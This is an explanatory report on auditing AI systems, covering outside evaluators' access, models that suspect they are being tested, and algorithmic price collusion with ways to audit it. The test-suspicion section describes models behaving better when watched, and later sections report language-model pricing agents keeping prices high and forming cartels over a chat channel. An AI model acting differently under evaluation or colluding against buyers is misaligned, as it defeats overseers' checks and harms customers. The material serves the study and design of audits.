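| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Voluntary | OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

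Employee-like access addresses a weakness of ordinary evaluations, in which the company decides what to show. An outsider who can talk to engineers and read internal documents may find a problem that nobody thought to test for. METR has this access because Anthropic invited it, so its staff are less independent than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them. Those examiners are stationed in the bank but work for a public authority, and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish.

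Some redaction is reasonable, because a report on a gap in a company's security monitoring could help someone exploit it. But the same redaction might remove the most important finding, leaving readers unable to judge it. "Narrow" redactions should in principle leave less room for this than a general right to remove confidential information, because a company can call almost any internal fact confidential. An evaluator could limit the damage by stating in every report whether the redactions changed its conclusions. Delays also matter more for AI models than for most products, since a finding published four months late may concern a model that the company has already replaced.

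METR works with both companies, so it can compare their practices, which an evaluator working with only one company cannot do. This overlap also shows how small the field is. If most leading developers rely on the same few organisations, a mistake in one evaluator's methods could affect the results for several models.

### Models that suspect a test

Even an evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish may not see how a model ordinarily behaves. TÜV Rheinland always told PIP when it was coming, so PIP could prepare. Even without notice, a language model might infer from the wording of a task, or from oddities in a simulated office, that it is being tested, and then behave better than usual.

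The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance when it has a chance to break a rule. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

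This shows that the evaluators could rarely observe the model without it considering that it might be in a test. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that the model behaves well outside tests. But the figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour. It also covers only one model in one set of tests.

To estimate from test results how often a model will fail in real work, an evaluator needs to know how often it suspects a test in both settings. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test cases, it will break the rule in about two of the remaining 40, and the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.2%. If the model suspects nothing in ordinary use, its true failure rate there is 5%, or 25 times the measured rate. If it is as suspicious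 in ordinary use as in tests, 0.2% is about right.

More test cases would not solve this, because evaluators would only measure the same misleading rate more precisely. They can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real tasks, though a more capable model may still detect the difference. They can also try to make the model less likely to detect a test by altering its internal calculations, but this requires deep access and might change other behaviour. Signatories to the code are expected to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, but the code cannot provide a reliable one.

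The most promising remedy is to examine how the model behaved in ordinary use, outside staged tests. A company that uses its own model for programming has records of thousands of ordinary tasks, and an embedded assessor could search them for broken rules and compare the rate with the test results. An evaluator who has access only to the model's API cannot make this comparison. Because the records cover only situations that have already occurred, an assessor can learn little from them about rare emergencies or about abilities the model has not yet had a chance to use.

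## How pricing algorithms can raise prices, and what the law reaches

Airlines, retailers and petrol stations increasingly let software set their prices, and none of the audits described so far would normally examine that software. It could keep prices supra-competitive, meaning higher than they would be if each seller responded to its competitors in its own interest.

Suppose two petrol stations buy fuel at €1.60 a litre. Competition would push the pump price down to €1.70, while a single owner of both stations would charge €1.80. If both charge €1.80, each earns more than under competition, but each could earn even more by charging €1.79 and taking the other's customers. The high price lasts only if something stops them from undercutting each other.

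### Three mechanisms, and one that is often confused with them

People can agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. The two sellers had set their repricing software to follow the agreement, which made cheating on it easier to spot and prevent.

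Some competing sellers buy pricing software from the same company and give it confidential information, such as the rents their tenants actually pay. The software pools this information and uses it to recommend prices to all of them. The sellers may never speak to one another.

Independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without being programmed to cooperate. Each seller runs its own software, which uses only that seller's sales data and perhaps rivals' public prices. The software learns that price cuts are unprofitable because rivals soon match them.

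Personalised pricing is a separate concern. A shop that charges one customer €40 and another €55 for the same shoes, because it predicts that the second will pay more, can do so without any help from its rivals. The two petrol stations could overcharge everyone equally without knowing anything about their customers. An auditor could find personalised pricing by comparing what different people pay at the same moment. Supra-competitive pricing is much harder to find, because the auditor has to estimate what everyone would have paid under competition.

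### The Q-learning simulations

The best-known evidence for independent learning comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two sellers of similar products, each using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and stored both sellers' prices from the previous period. It kept a table of the estimated long-run value of each price for every possible pair of previous prices, with 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. It chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on the table.

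They measured the outcome by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive profit is 10, monopoly profit is 20 and the sellers earn 18 each, their gain is 80% of the difference between the two. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. The gain fell as they added sellers, but was still substantial with three or four.

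High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined what happened when one seller cut its price. The other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. When the algorithms had no memory, and so could not retaliate, the gain was modest. The gain also fell from over 80% to 16% when the algorithms cared much less about future profit, and up to 12 points of that 16% could come from the limited choice of prices. Both results are what one would expect if the threat of retaliation was holding prices up.

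In a later four-seller version of the same market, retaliation can make a price cut unprofitable. A seller that cuts its price while the others charge the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, but its profit drops to 0.08 if the others respond with competitive prices. It gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 in every period of the price war, so the losses exceed the gain after two periods. This assumes that the seller cares about later periods. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) states more generally that tacit collusion, meaning collusion without communication, is sustainable only if the sellers are patient enough.

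### Two objections to the simulations

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning takes far too long. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but add that prices start rising much earlier.

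Den Boer and his co-authors also note that the simulated sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings, choose from the same prices and start at the same moment. A seller could do better by switching to another pricing rule. They think this suggests that real companies would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that carry out a cartel or that someone has programmed to collude.

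Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, offer another explanation. Using algorithms that operate batteries as an example, they show that outcomes that look collusive can come from poor exploration. For instance, if two algorithms try low prices only a few times, and mostly at the same time, both will record poor profits and stop charging low prices. Neither will learn that it could have gained by undercutting a rival whose price stayed high.

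*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) supports this view with even simpler algorithms that cannot observe their rivals. These algorithms still often learn behaviour that looks collusive, although they cannot detect price cuts and so cannot be retaliating against them.

The objection about exploration only partly applies to the original simulations. Calvano and colleagues checked whether each algorithm could have earned more against its rival's final strategy. With fairly extensive exploration, neither could in about half the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only 0.2%. Poor learning is therefore unlikely to explain the results of those sessions. The objection about time and synchronisation is harder to answer, because the checks covered what the algorithms eventually learned, not whether a company would wait for them to learn it.

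Later work has shown that learning algorithms do not usually collude, and the outcome depends on the algorithm, its rival and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached roughly competitive prices. In one of the exceptions, an algorithm called UCB played against itself and stayed close to the maximum price. These results are compatible with those of the earlier simulations, because the seven algorithms did not include Q-learning and buyers in the earlier simulations were less sensitive to price.

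### German petrol stations

Field evidence is scarcer because companies rarely disclose what software they use. The main study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, and a station might adopt it because its margins are already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on one station's circumstances.

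Pricing algorithms raised margins only at petrol stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents to the price per litre.

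The comparison with monopoly stations is the strongest part of the evidence. If the software had merely predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. But the study does not show how the software raised margins. Independent algorithms might have learned not to undercut each other, or a common vendor might have made rivals' prices move together. Harrington (2024) notes that stations in Germany widely adopted the product of one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, seem about right to conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

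### Language models as pricing agents

Companies can now use a general-purpose language model to set prices, without a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, the models received recent prices and their own sales and profits, wrote notes for their next turn and set a price. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

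Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, each tested in 21 runs. The first version repeated the importance of profit, and the sellers' total profit came close to a monopolist's. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more products, and prices were lower. A company could easily choose the first version without intending any harm.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices up. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the next step. The model then set a substantially higher price. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

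These agents do not need hundreds of thousands of periods, so the objection about time largely fails for them. The objection about identical algorithms is also weaker. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers using cheap models from four companies. It covered every combination in which all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different one. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

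| Model used by all four sellers | Share of possible extra profit captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT result was bad for buyers because prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so high that sellers lost too many customers. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than unmixed ones, although the market with one seller per model was less collusive than the unmixed average. Lee also found that Gemini tended to raise the price but earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude sellers, which priced slightly below it. An authority that punished only the company that raised the price could miss those that profited most.

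All the sellers in these experiments still started at the same time, with the same instructions and a full view of one another's prices. Bichler and colleagues changed some of these conditions. Language models kept prices high when they received the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models were given only summaries of their own results and updated their strategy every 25 or 50 periods. Hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. Each variant ran only five times and results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

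A better competitor can also bring down a high price. In another of their experiments, an algorithm that learned from all the available price information priced just below the language model and earned 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell sharply. If real markets contain enough such competitors, the laboratory results overstate the danger. No study has yet shown how often language models raise prices in real markets, although Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

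### What EU competition law reaches

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, but it requires some direct or indirect contact through which competitors replace competition with cooperation. The Court of Justice has long accepted that a company may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and both keep the price at €1.80 are therefore generally acting lawfully, even though drivers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

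| Practice | Contact between rivals | Position under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a human agreement | Direct | Unlawful |
| A shared vendor pools confidential data | Through the vendor | Can be unlawful, particularly if sellers know how it works |
| Independent algorithms learn to keep prices high | None | Generally lawful |
| One seller personalises its prices | None needed | Not covered, but consumer and data protection law apply |

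The leading case on shared software is *Eturas*. In 2009 the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the system to apply it. The agencies had not necessarily spoken to one another. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about the cap. A national court could presume that the agency knew if there was other evidence and the agency had a fair chance to rebut the presumption. An agency that knew and did nothing could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, unless, for instance, it publicly objected, reported the cap to the authorities or consistently gave larger discounts.

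*Eturas* makes it risky for companies to accept a common pricing restriction silently. It does not help an authority when each company has bought or built its own software and nobody has proposed a common restriction. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a company cannot escape liability by blaming its pricing algorithm, because the algorithm remains under its control. They also say that feeding competitors' sensitive information into a shared pricing tool can amount to collusion. But the guidelines cannot remove the treaty's requirement of an agreement or concerted practice.

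Software that communicates would be easier for the law to reach. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a blog post about a simulated auction, models with an optional chat channel repeatedly used it to form cartels and set minimum prices, although nobody had told them to collude. If two companies' agents did this in a real market, the messages would be evidence of contact, and the companies would have trouble arguing that their agents acted independently. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study a harder case, in which two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model. The model's developer is a common supplier, but buying the same general-purpose product as a rival hardly amounts to agreeing on prices.

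Article 102, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position, is another possible route. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article by AI-assisted staff, reports that the Commission adopted new guidelines in September 2026 under which shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance. An authority could then treat several companies as jointly dominant, but it would still have to prove an abuse, and the guidelines concern conduct that excludes competitors rather than high prices.

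National law can go further. Since 2023 Germany's competition authority has been able to impose remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a serious and lasting disruption of competition, even if nobody has broken the law. It could in principle use this power against independent algorithms in a petrol market.

### Should tacit collusion by algorithms be illegal?

The case for closing the gap is that a higher price harms buyers equally whether people agreed on it or software learned it. The objection is that competing companies have to be able to respond to each other. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite the American judge Stephen Breyer, who asked how a court could order a company to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. A ban on charging the same price as a rival would punish many companies that had done nothing wrong.

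That argument is weaker for software than for people. A court cannot make a manager forget a rival's price, but it can forbid a program from using that price as an input. The experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that this restriction could sometimes lower prices. It could also raise them, since a seller that cannot see its rival's discount cannot match it. A general ban would therefore be premature, though an authority could reasonably impose the restriction in a market where it had good evidence of harm.

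### RealPage and the newer American laws

American law has a similar gap. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", and later decisions have required evidence of an agreement. American authorities have therefore concentrated on shared vendors.

In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), the government argued that the software gave landlords a hidden way to share confidential information and align their rents. The government did not have to show that an algorithm had learned to collude by itself.

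RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and to accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms make it harder for landlords to coordinate through current data, but RealPage can still recommend rents based on public information.

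Several states and cities have passed laws on pricing algorithms rather than relying only on individual cases. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that processes competitors' non-public data, though Hartline and colleagues describe this more broadly as an outright ban on algorithms. New York State passed a law in 2025 against rent-setting software that coordinates landlords' decisions. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in all industries and makes it easier to bring a case, but claims about using such an algorithm to restrain trade still require some form of agreement. None of these laws clearly covers two companies whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

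New York also requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. EU consumer law has required a similar notice for online sales since 2022. These notices help customers who suspect personalised pricing, but they would not show that everyone is paying too much.

### Where an audit duty could come from

The AI Act treats software that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, but not most other pricing software. Its conformity assessments will therefore rarely cover the software discussed here, and they would not test whether prices were above the competitive level. A duty to audit pricing software for that would have to come from competition, consumer or platform law.

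Competition law fits this problem best. The monitor in the RealPage settlement shows how an authority can require outside scrutiny of one company after a case. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding, including a promise to accept a monitor. Neither measure requires routine audits of companies that nobody has investigated, so those would need new legislation.

Consumer law could require companies to prove that their notices about personalised prices are accurate. The Digital Services Act already requires audits of the largest platforms' own systems and conduct, but not of the repricing software used by shops that sell through a marketplace. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes the most powerful platforms submit an independently audited description of how they profile consumers. An auditor could learn something about personalised pricing from that description, but little about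 whether rival sellers compete.

Such an audit would have to examine more than the program and its instructions, because experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that the information a language model receives also affects its prices. An auditor who read only the instructions could easily pass a system that overcharges customers. The prices the system set and the sales that followed are more direct evidence, and an auditor can test them statistically without access to the code.

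## Testing a pricing algorithm for collusion from its own records

A seller that keeps its price above the competitive level usually passes up short-term profit from undercutting its rivals. If its software records prices and sales in enough detail, an auditor can estimate the lost profit without seeing the code. Hartline and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in 2024. The test has a clear mathematical basis, but it needs a huge amount of data and a good estimate of the seller's costs.

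### Four ways to audit pricing software

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | The code and, for learning software, what it has learned | Whether someone programmed it to punish price cuts | Learned strategies may not be visible in the code |
| Running simulated inputs | A working copy of the software | How it responds to situations the auditor thought of | It may behave differently in the real market |
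| Attaching a monitor | Control over the price the seller finally charges | Whether the software's suggestions beat simple alternatives | It works slowly and needs the seller's true costs |
| Testing logged data | A record of prices, probabilities and sales | Whether the seller's actual prices suited the market it faced | It needs a lot of data and a narrow estimate of costs |

Harrington proposed the first two methods in 2018. When people set prices, an authority can see the prices but not the strategy behind them, so courts look for communication between competitors. But a pricing algorithm's strategy is written in its code. An authority could therefore ban algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, and prove a violation by reading the code or by feeding the algorithm data and watching the prices it sets.

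Reading code works best for rules that a person wrote, such as "match any price cut within an hour". An expert can learn little about what a neural network will do by reading its code. The Q-learning programs in the simulations described earlier contain no instruction to collude for an expert to find. Hartline and colleagues add that code reviews are expensive and could leak trade secrets.

An auditor can test an algorithm on simulated inputs without understanding its code, but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of inputs. A program with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

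The software might also detect the test. Volkswagen installed software on diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only while a test was running. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A pricing program could similarly detect an audit and change how it sets prices if the auditor's invented customers behaved too regularly. It might also price differently without anyone intending it, because the simulated market differs from the one it learned in.

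Simulation has one advantage over logs, which is that an auditor can cut a rival's price and see whether the software retaliates. In a stable cartel, months may pass without a price cut, so the log would contain no retaliation.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed the third method in 2023. Their monitor, called a pricing wrapper, sits between the software and the market. It uses the software's suggested price unless the evidence shows that another price would earn more. If the software keeps suggesting €1.80 when €1.79 would earn more that day, the wrapper eventually switches to €1.79. This prevents collusion instead of proving it afterwards, but the seller has to give up some control over its prices. A seller could also steer the wrapper towards a higher price by giving it a false cost.

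### Why responding to the market counts as non-collusion

In the fourth method, Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as not colluding if it approximately best-responds. A seller best-responds if it charges the price that earns it the most, given current demand and its rivals' current prices.

If two petrol stations both charge €1.80, neither is best-responding by this standard, because each would earn more today by charging €1.79. The test is designed to exclude the fear of retaliation tomorrow, because that fear keeps a collusive price in place.

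A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and researchers already know algorithms that satisfy it. The standard also allows rivals' prices to move together for innocent reasons. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on a Tuesday without colluding, because they all know that demand is higher on weekdays.

The standard is stricter than current competition law, which lets companies adapt intelligently to their rivals. It can also catch sellers that aren't colluding but fail to best-respond because they are bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues accept this, but they argue that good algorithms are easy enough to find that the law could require sellers to use one. That seems reasonable for a large airline, but less so for a small shop that always sets prices by adding 30% to its costs.

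### Calibrated regret in a market with two sellers

To measure how far a seller is from best-responding, the auditor calculates its calibrated regret. This is the average extra profit the seller would have made by consistently replacing each price it used with the best alternative. For one replacement rule, the extra profit per round is:

R(σ, c) = (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

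Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and c is the seller's cost per unit. The demand xₜ(p) is the chance of a sale at price p in that round. The rule σ swaps each price for another, for example replacing every price of 0.60 with 0.52. Calibrated regret is the largest R that any such rule achieves. If the software draws its prices at random, the auditor averages over the prices it could have drawn.

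Hartline and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. One buyer arrives per round, willing to pay up to a random amount between 0 and 1 for each product. The buyer chooses the better deal, or buys nothing if both prices are too high. The best prices and the regret below follow from their set-up.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.20 |
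| Competitive price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Profit per round under competition | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Collusive price | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Profit per round under collusion | 0.171 | 0.120 |
| Best price if the rival keeps its collusive price | 0.521 | 0.560 |
| Profit at that price | 0.177 | 0.130 |
| Regret | 0.006 | 0.009 |

When seller 2 charges 0.66, seller 1's demand is about 0.942 minus its own price, for any price up to 0.66. At a price of 0.60, seller 1 sells to 34.2% of buyers and earns 0.50 on each sale, or 0.171 per round. Its most profitable price is 0.521, halfway between its cost and 0.942. At that price, it would sell to 42.1% of buyers and earn 0.421 on each sale, or 0.177 per round.

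The regret is only 0.006 because a seller loses little profit by pricing slightly away from its best price. Seller 1 charges 15% more than its best price but gives up less than 4% of its profit. Buyers lose more, with the share who buy nothing rising from about 28% under competition to 40% under collusion. The test therefore has to detect a seller's very small loss to catch a much larger harm to buyers.

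### Why the best single price is too weak a comparison

A simpler measure, best-fixed-price regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout. A seller that knows something about its customers can collude and still have no regret on this measure.

Suppose seller 2 charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognise buyers who would pay at most 0.5 for either product. Seller 1 charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.020 per round from the first group and 0.158 from the second, or 0.178 in total. The best single price would have earned it 0.177, so seller 1 appears to be doing as well as it could.

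Calibrated regret reveals the problem because the auditor can replace one price and keep the other. If seller 1 had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, its profit from the second group would have risen from 0.158 to 0.171. The simpler measure does not detect this loss because of seller 1's discount for the poorer buyers.

### What the log contains, and how the auditor estimates unseen demand

For each round, the seller has to record the probability that its software would choose each price, the price it charged, and the resulting demand. The log shows whether a buyer bought at 0.60, but not whether the same buyer would have bought at 0.50.

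The auditor fills this gap with a propensity-score estimate, which gives more weight to prices the seller rarely tries:

- If the seller charged p in round t, estimated demand at p is the observed demand divided by the probability of choosing p.
- If it charged another price, the estimate for p in that round is zero.

An estimate from one round is usually far off, but the average over many rounds is close to the true value. Suppose seller 1 charges 0.60 in 96% of rounds and each of four other prices in 1%. In 10,000 rounds it charges 0.50 about 100 times and makes 44 sales at that price. Each sale counts as 1 / 0.01 = 100, so estimated demand at 0.50 is 4,400 / 10,000 = 0.44, compared with a true figure of 0.442.

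The method works because chance decides when the seller tries 0.50. If a manager tried low prices only on quiet days, low prices would look less attractive than they are. The auditor therefore has to know that the software drew its prices from the recorded probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest using cryptography to stop the seller from writing suitable probabilities into the log afterwards.

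In this example, the 95% margin of error on the estimate of 0.44 is about 0.13, which is far too wide to tell whether 0.50 would have earned more than 0.60.

### The cost range and the pass rule

The auditor usually does not know the seller's exact cost, so it sets a range of plausible costs, calculates the regret for each, and uses the lowest regret. This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. The result is called plausible calibrated regret.

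The auditor also chooses a target regret, r, and adds a margin of error, δ. The seller passes if:

lowest estimated regret + δ ≤ 2r

If the software gives every price at least the same minimum probability π in every round, the margin is:

δ = k × p̄ × (1/π + 1) × √(2 × ln(2k²/α) / T)

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, and α is the accepted chance of error. The margin shrinks as the seller logs more rounds or tries unusual prices more often. The auditor adds the margin to the regret, so a seller with too little data fails.

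With enough rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, provided it has experimented enough. A seller whose plausible regret exceeds 2r fails with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem guarantees neither result for a seller in between.

### How many rounds the test needs

Rearranging the formula gives the number of rounds needed for a chosen margin:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ / δ)² × (1/π + 1)²

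One example has five price levels, a maximum price of 1, 95% confidence, a minimum probability of 0.01 for each price and a margin of 0.1. The logarithm is then ln(1,000), or about 6.91. The next two factors are 50² = 2,500 and 101² = 10,201. The result is 2 × 6.91 × 2,500 × 10,201, or about 350 million rounds.

The number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many rounds. The theorem of Hartline and colleagues has ε where the formula above has δ, but in their proof ε is the target regret, and the margin must be at most half of it. A target regret of 0.1 therefore takes about 1.4 billion rounds, rather than the 350 million needed for a margin of 0.1.

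Even that target would be useless in the two-seller market. The test is guaranteed to catch only regret above 0.2, and seller 1's regret would be just 0.177 even if it priced itself out of the market. To catch seller 1's actual regret of 0.006, the auditor would need a target of about 0.003 and a margin of 0.0015. That would take about 1.6 trillion rounds, or roughly 50,000 years at one sale opportunity per second.

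These figures are worst-case bounds. That many rounds are guaranteed to be enough even if demand changes in the most misleading way possible, but fewer might also be enough. If demand were stable, an ordinary 95% margin of error for the single comparison between 0.60 and 0.50 would fall to 0.0015 after about 11 million rounds. A busy online marketplace could collect that much data, but a petrol station with 500 customers a day, each counting as one round, would need about 60 years.

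The gap between 11 million and 1.6 trillion comes partly from making few assumptions. A regulator could assume that demand changes slowly and use a smaller margin, but a seller could then challenge a bad result by disputing that assumption. If the regulator kept the published pass rule, the worst-case margin would apply however stable the market was, and honest sellers would fail for lack of data.

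### The 2025 refinement

The original test requires the software to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Many sellers would object, such as those that charge 2.99 and never 3.00. Hartline and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025 by using pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the log.

Raising a price normally does not increase demand. So if a seller has never tried a price, the auditor assumes demand there is as high as at the nearest lower price the seller has tried. Suppose seller 1 sometimes charges 0.50 but never 0.55. True demand at 0.55 is 0.392, but the auditor uses the figure for 0.50, which is 0.442. Seller 1 then appears able to earn 0.199 at 0.55, and its regret appears to be 0.028 instead of 0.006.

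If the seller has never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought at one. A shop that has always charged 0.60 would therefore appear to have given up a lot of profit by not charging 0.55, and it would fail the test. Sellers no longer have to try every price, but in practice they still have to try some lower ones.

The same paper strengthens the case against best-fixed-price regret. Many common learning algorithms keep that regret low by favouring whichever price has earned the most so far. Hartline and colleagues prove that a rival can exploit this in some markets, even when neither seller has private information about buyers. Both sellers then charge prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the time and earn more than under competition, yet both have almost no best-fixed-price regret. If the auditor knows their costs, at least one of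 them must have more than negligible calibrated regret at such prices.

Hartline and colleagues also note that the test applies to a period of trading, not to the software itself. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a competitive program and a collusive one, and the competitive one runs, the seller passes, because no log can show what the other program would have done. Passing once is therefore weak evidence about next year, and an authority would have to repeat the test.

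### The hidden-cost problem

A high price can result from collusion or high costs, and an auditor cannot tell which from the log alone. The table shows how seller 1's regret changes with the cost the auditor assumes, with seller 1's price fixed at 0.60 and its rival's at 0.66.

| Assumed cost | Best price | Regret at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | 0.521 | 0.0062 |
| 0.15 | 0.546 | 0.0029 |
| 0.20 | 0.571 | 0.0008 |
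| 0.258 | 0.600 | 0 |

If the auditor's range extends to 0.258, the collusive price looks optimal no matter how much data the auditor has. Even a range that stops at 0.15 halves the regret, so detecting it takes roughly four times as much data.

A seller charging well above the competitive price can pass the test without anyone lying. Hartline and colleagues simulated the same market with a simple form of Q-learning that keeps no record of either seller's past prices, and gave both programs the correct costs. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, Seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor's range of possible costs included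 0.3.

That comparison used the estimates without the margin of error. The formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds with 19 possible prices and software that experimented in only 1% of rounds. Nobody in this market can earn more than 1 per round. The simulation shows that the estimates can be informative long before the pass rule is usable.

Sellers could also exploit the problem deliberately. If the two sellers gave their software false costs of 0.258 and 0.38, programs that best-responded perfectly would charge 0.60 and 0.66. Both would pass if the auditor found those costs plausible. Hartline and colleagues reply that people can already pretend to have high costs, so the test at least reduces a new problem to an old one. I find that only partly reassuring, because software can act on a false cost more consistently than a manager can.

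An authority can narrow the range by investigating the business. For a petrol station, wholesale invoices would narrow it considerably. For an airline, the cost of selling a seat today includes losing the chance to sell it for more tomorrow, which depends on the airline's own forecast. The test also assumes that a seller's cost is constant throughout the log, although fuel costs can change daily. The auditor would have to divide the log into periods with similar costs, leaving less data for each test.

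### Later tests and criticisms

One criticism is that prices can stay high even when one seller behaves as the test requires. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller uses software with low calibrated regret, while the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. The second seller never reacts to its rival, so it makes no threats, yet both earn more than they would under competition. In *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that regulators find it very hard to object to prices when there is no threat or agreement.

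Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because only the seller with the fixed distribution is behaving non-competitively. That seller would fail the test and the other would pass, so an authority that audited only the other would find nothing wrong and miss the reason for the high prices. Even with the failing seller's log, an auditor might not be able to tell whether that seller was manipulating the market or just pricing naively. Hartline concludes that regulators would have to act against both kinds of seller, and concedes that this may be difficult in practice.

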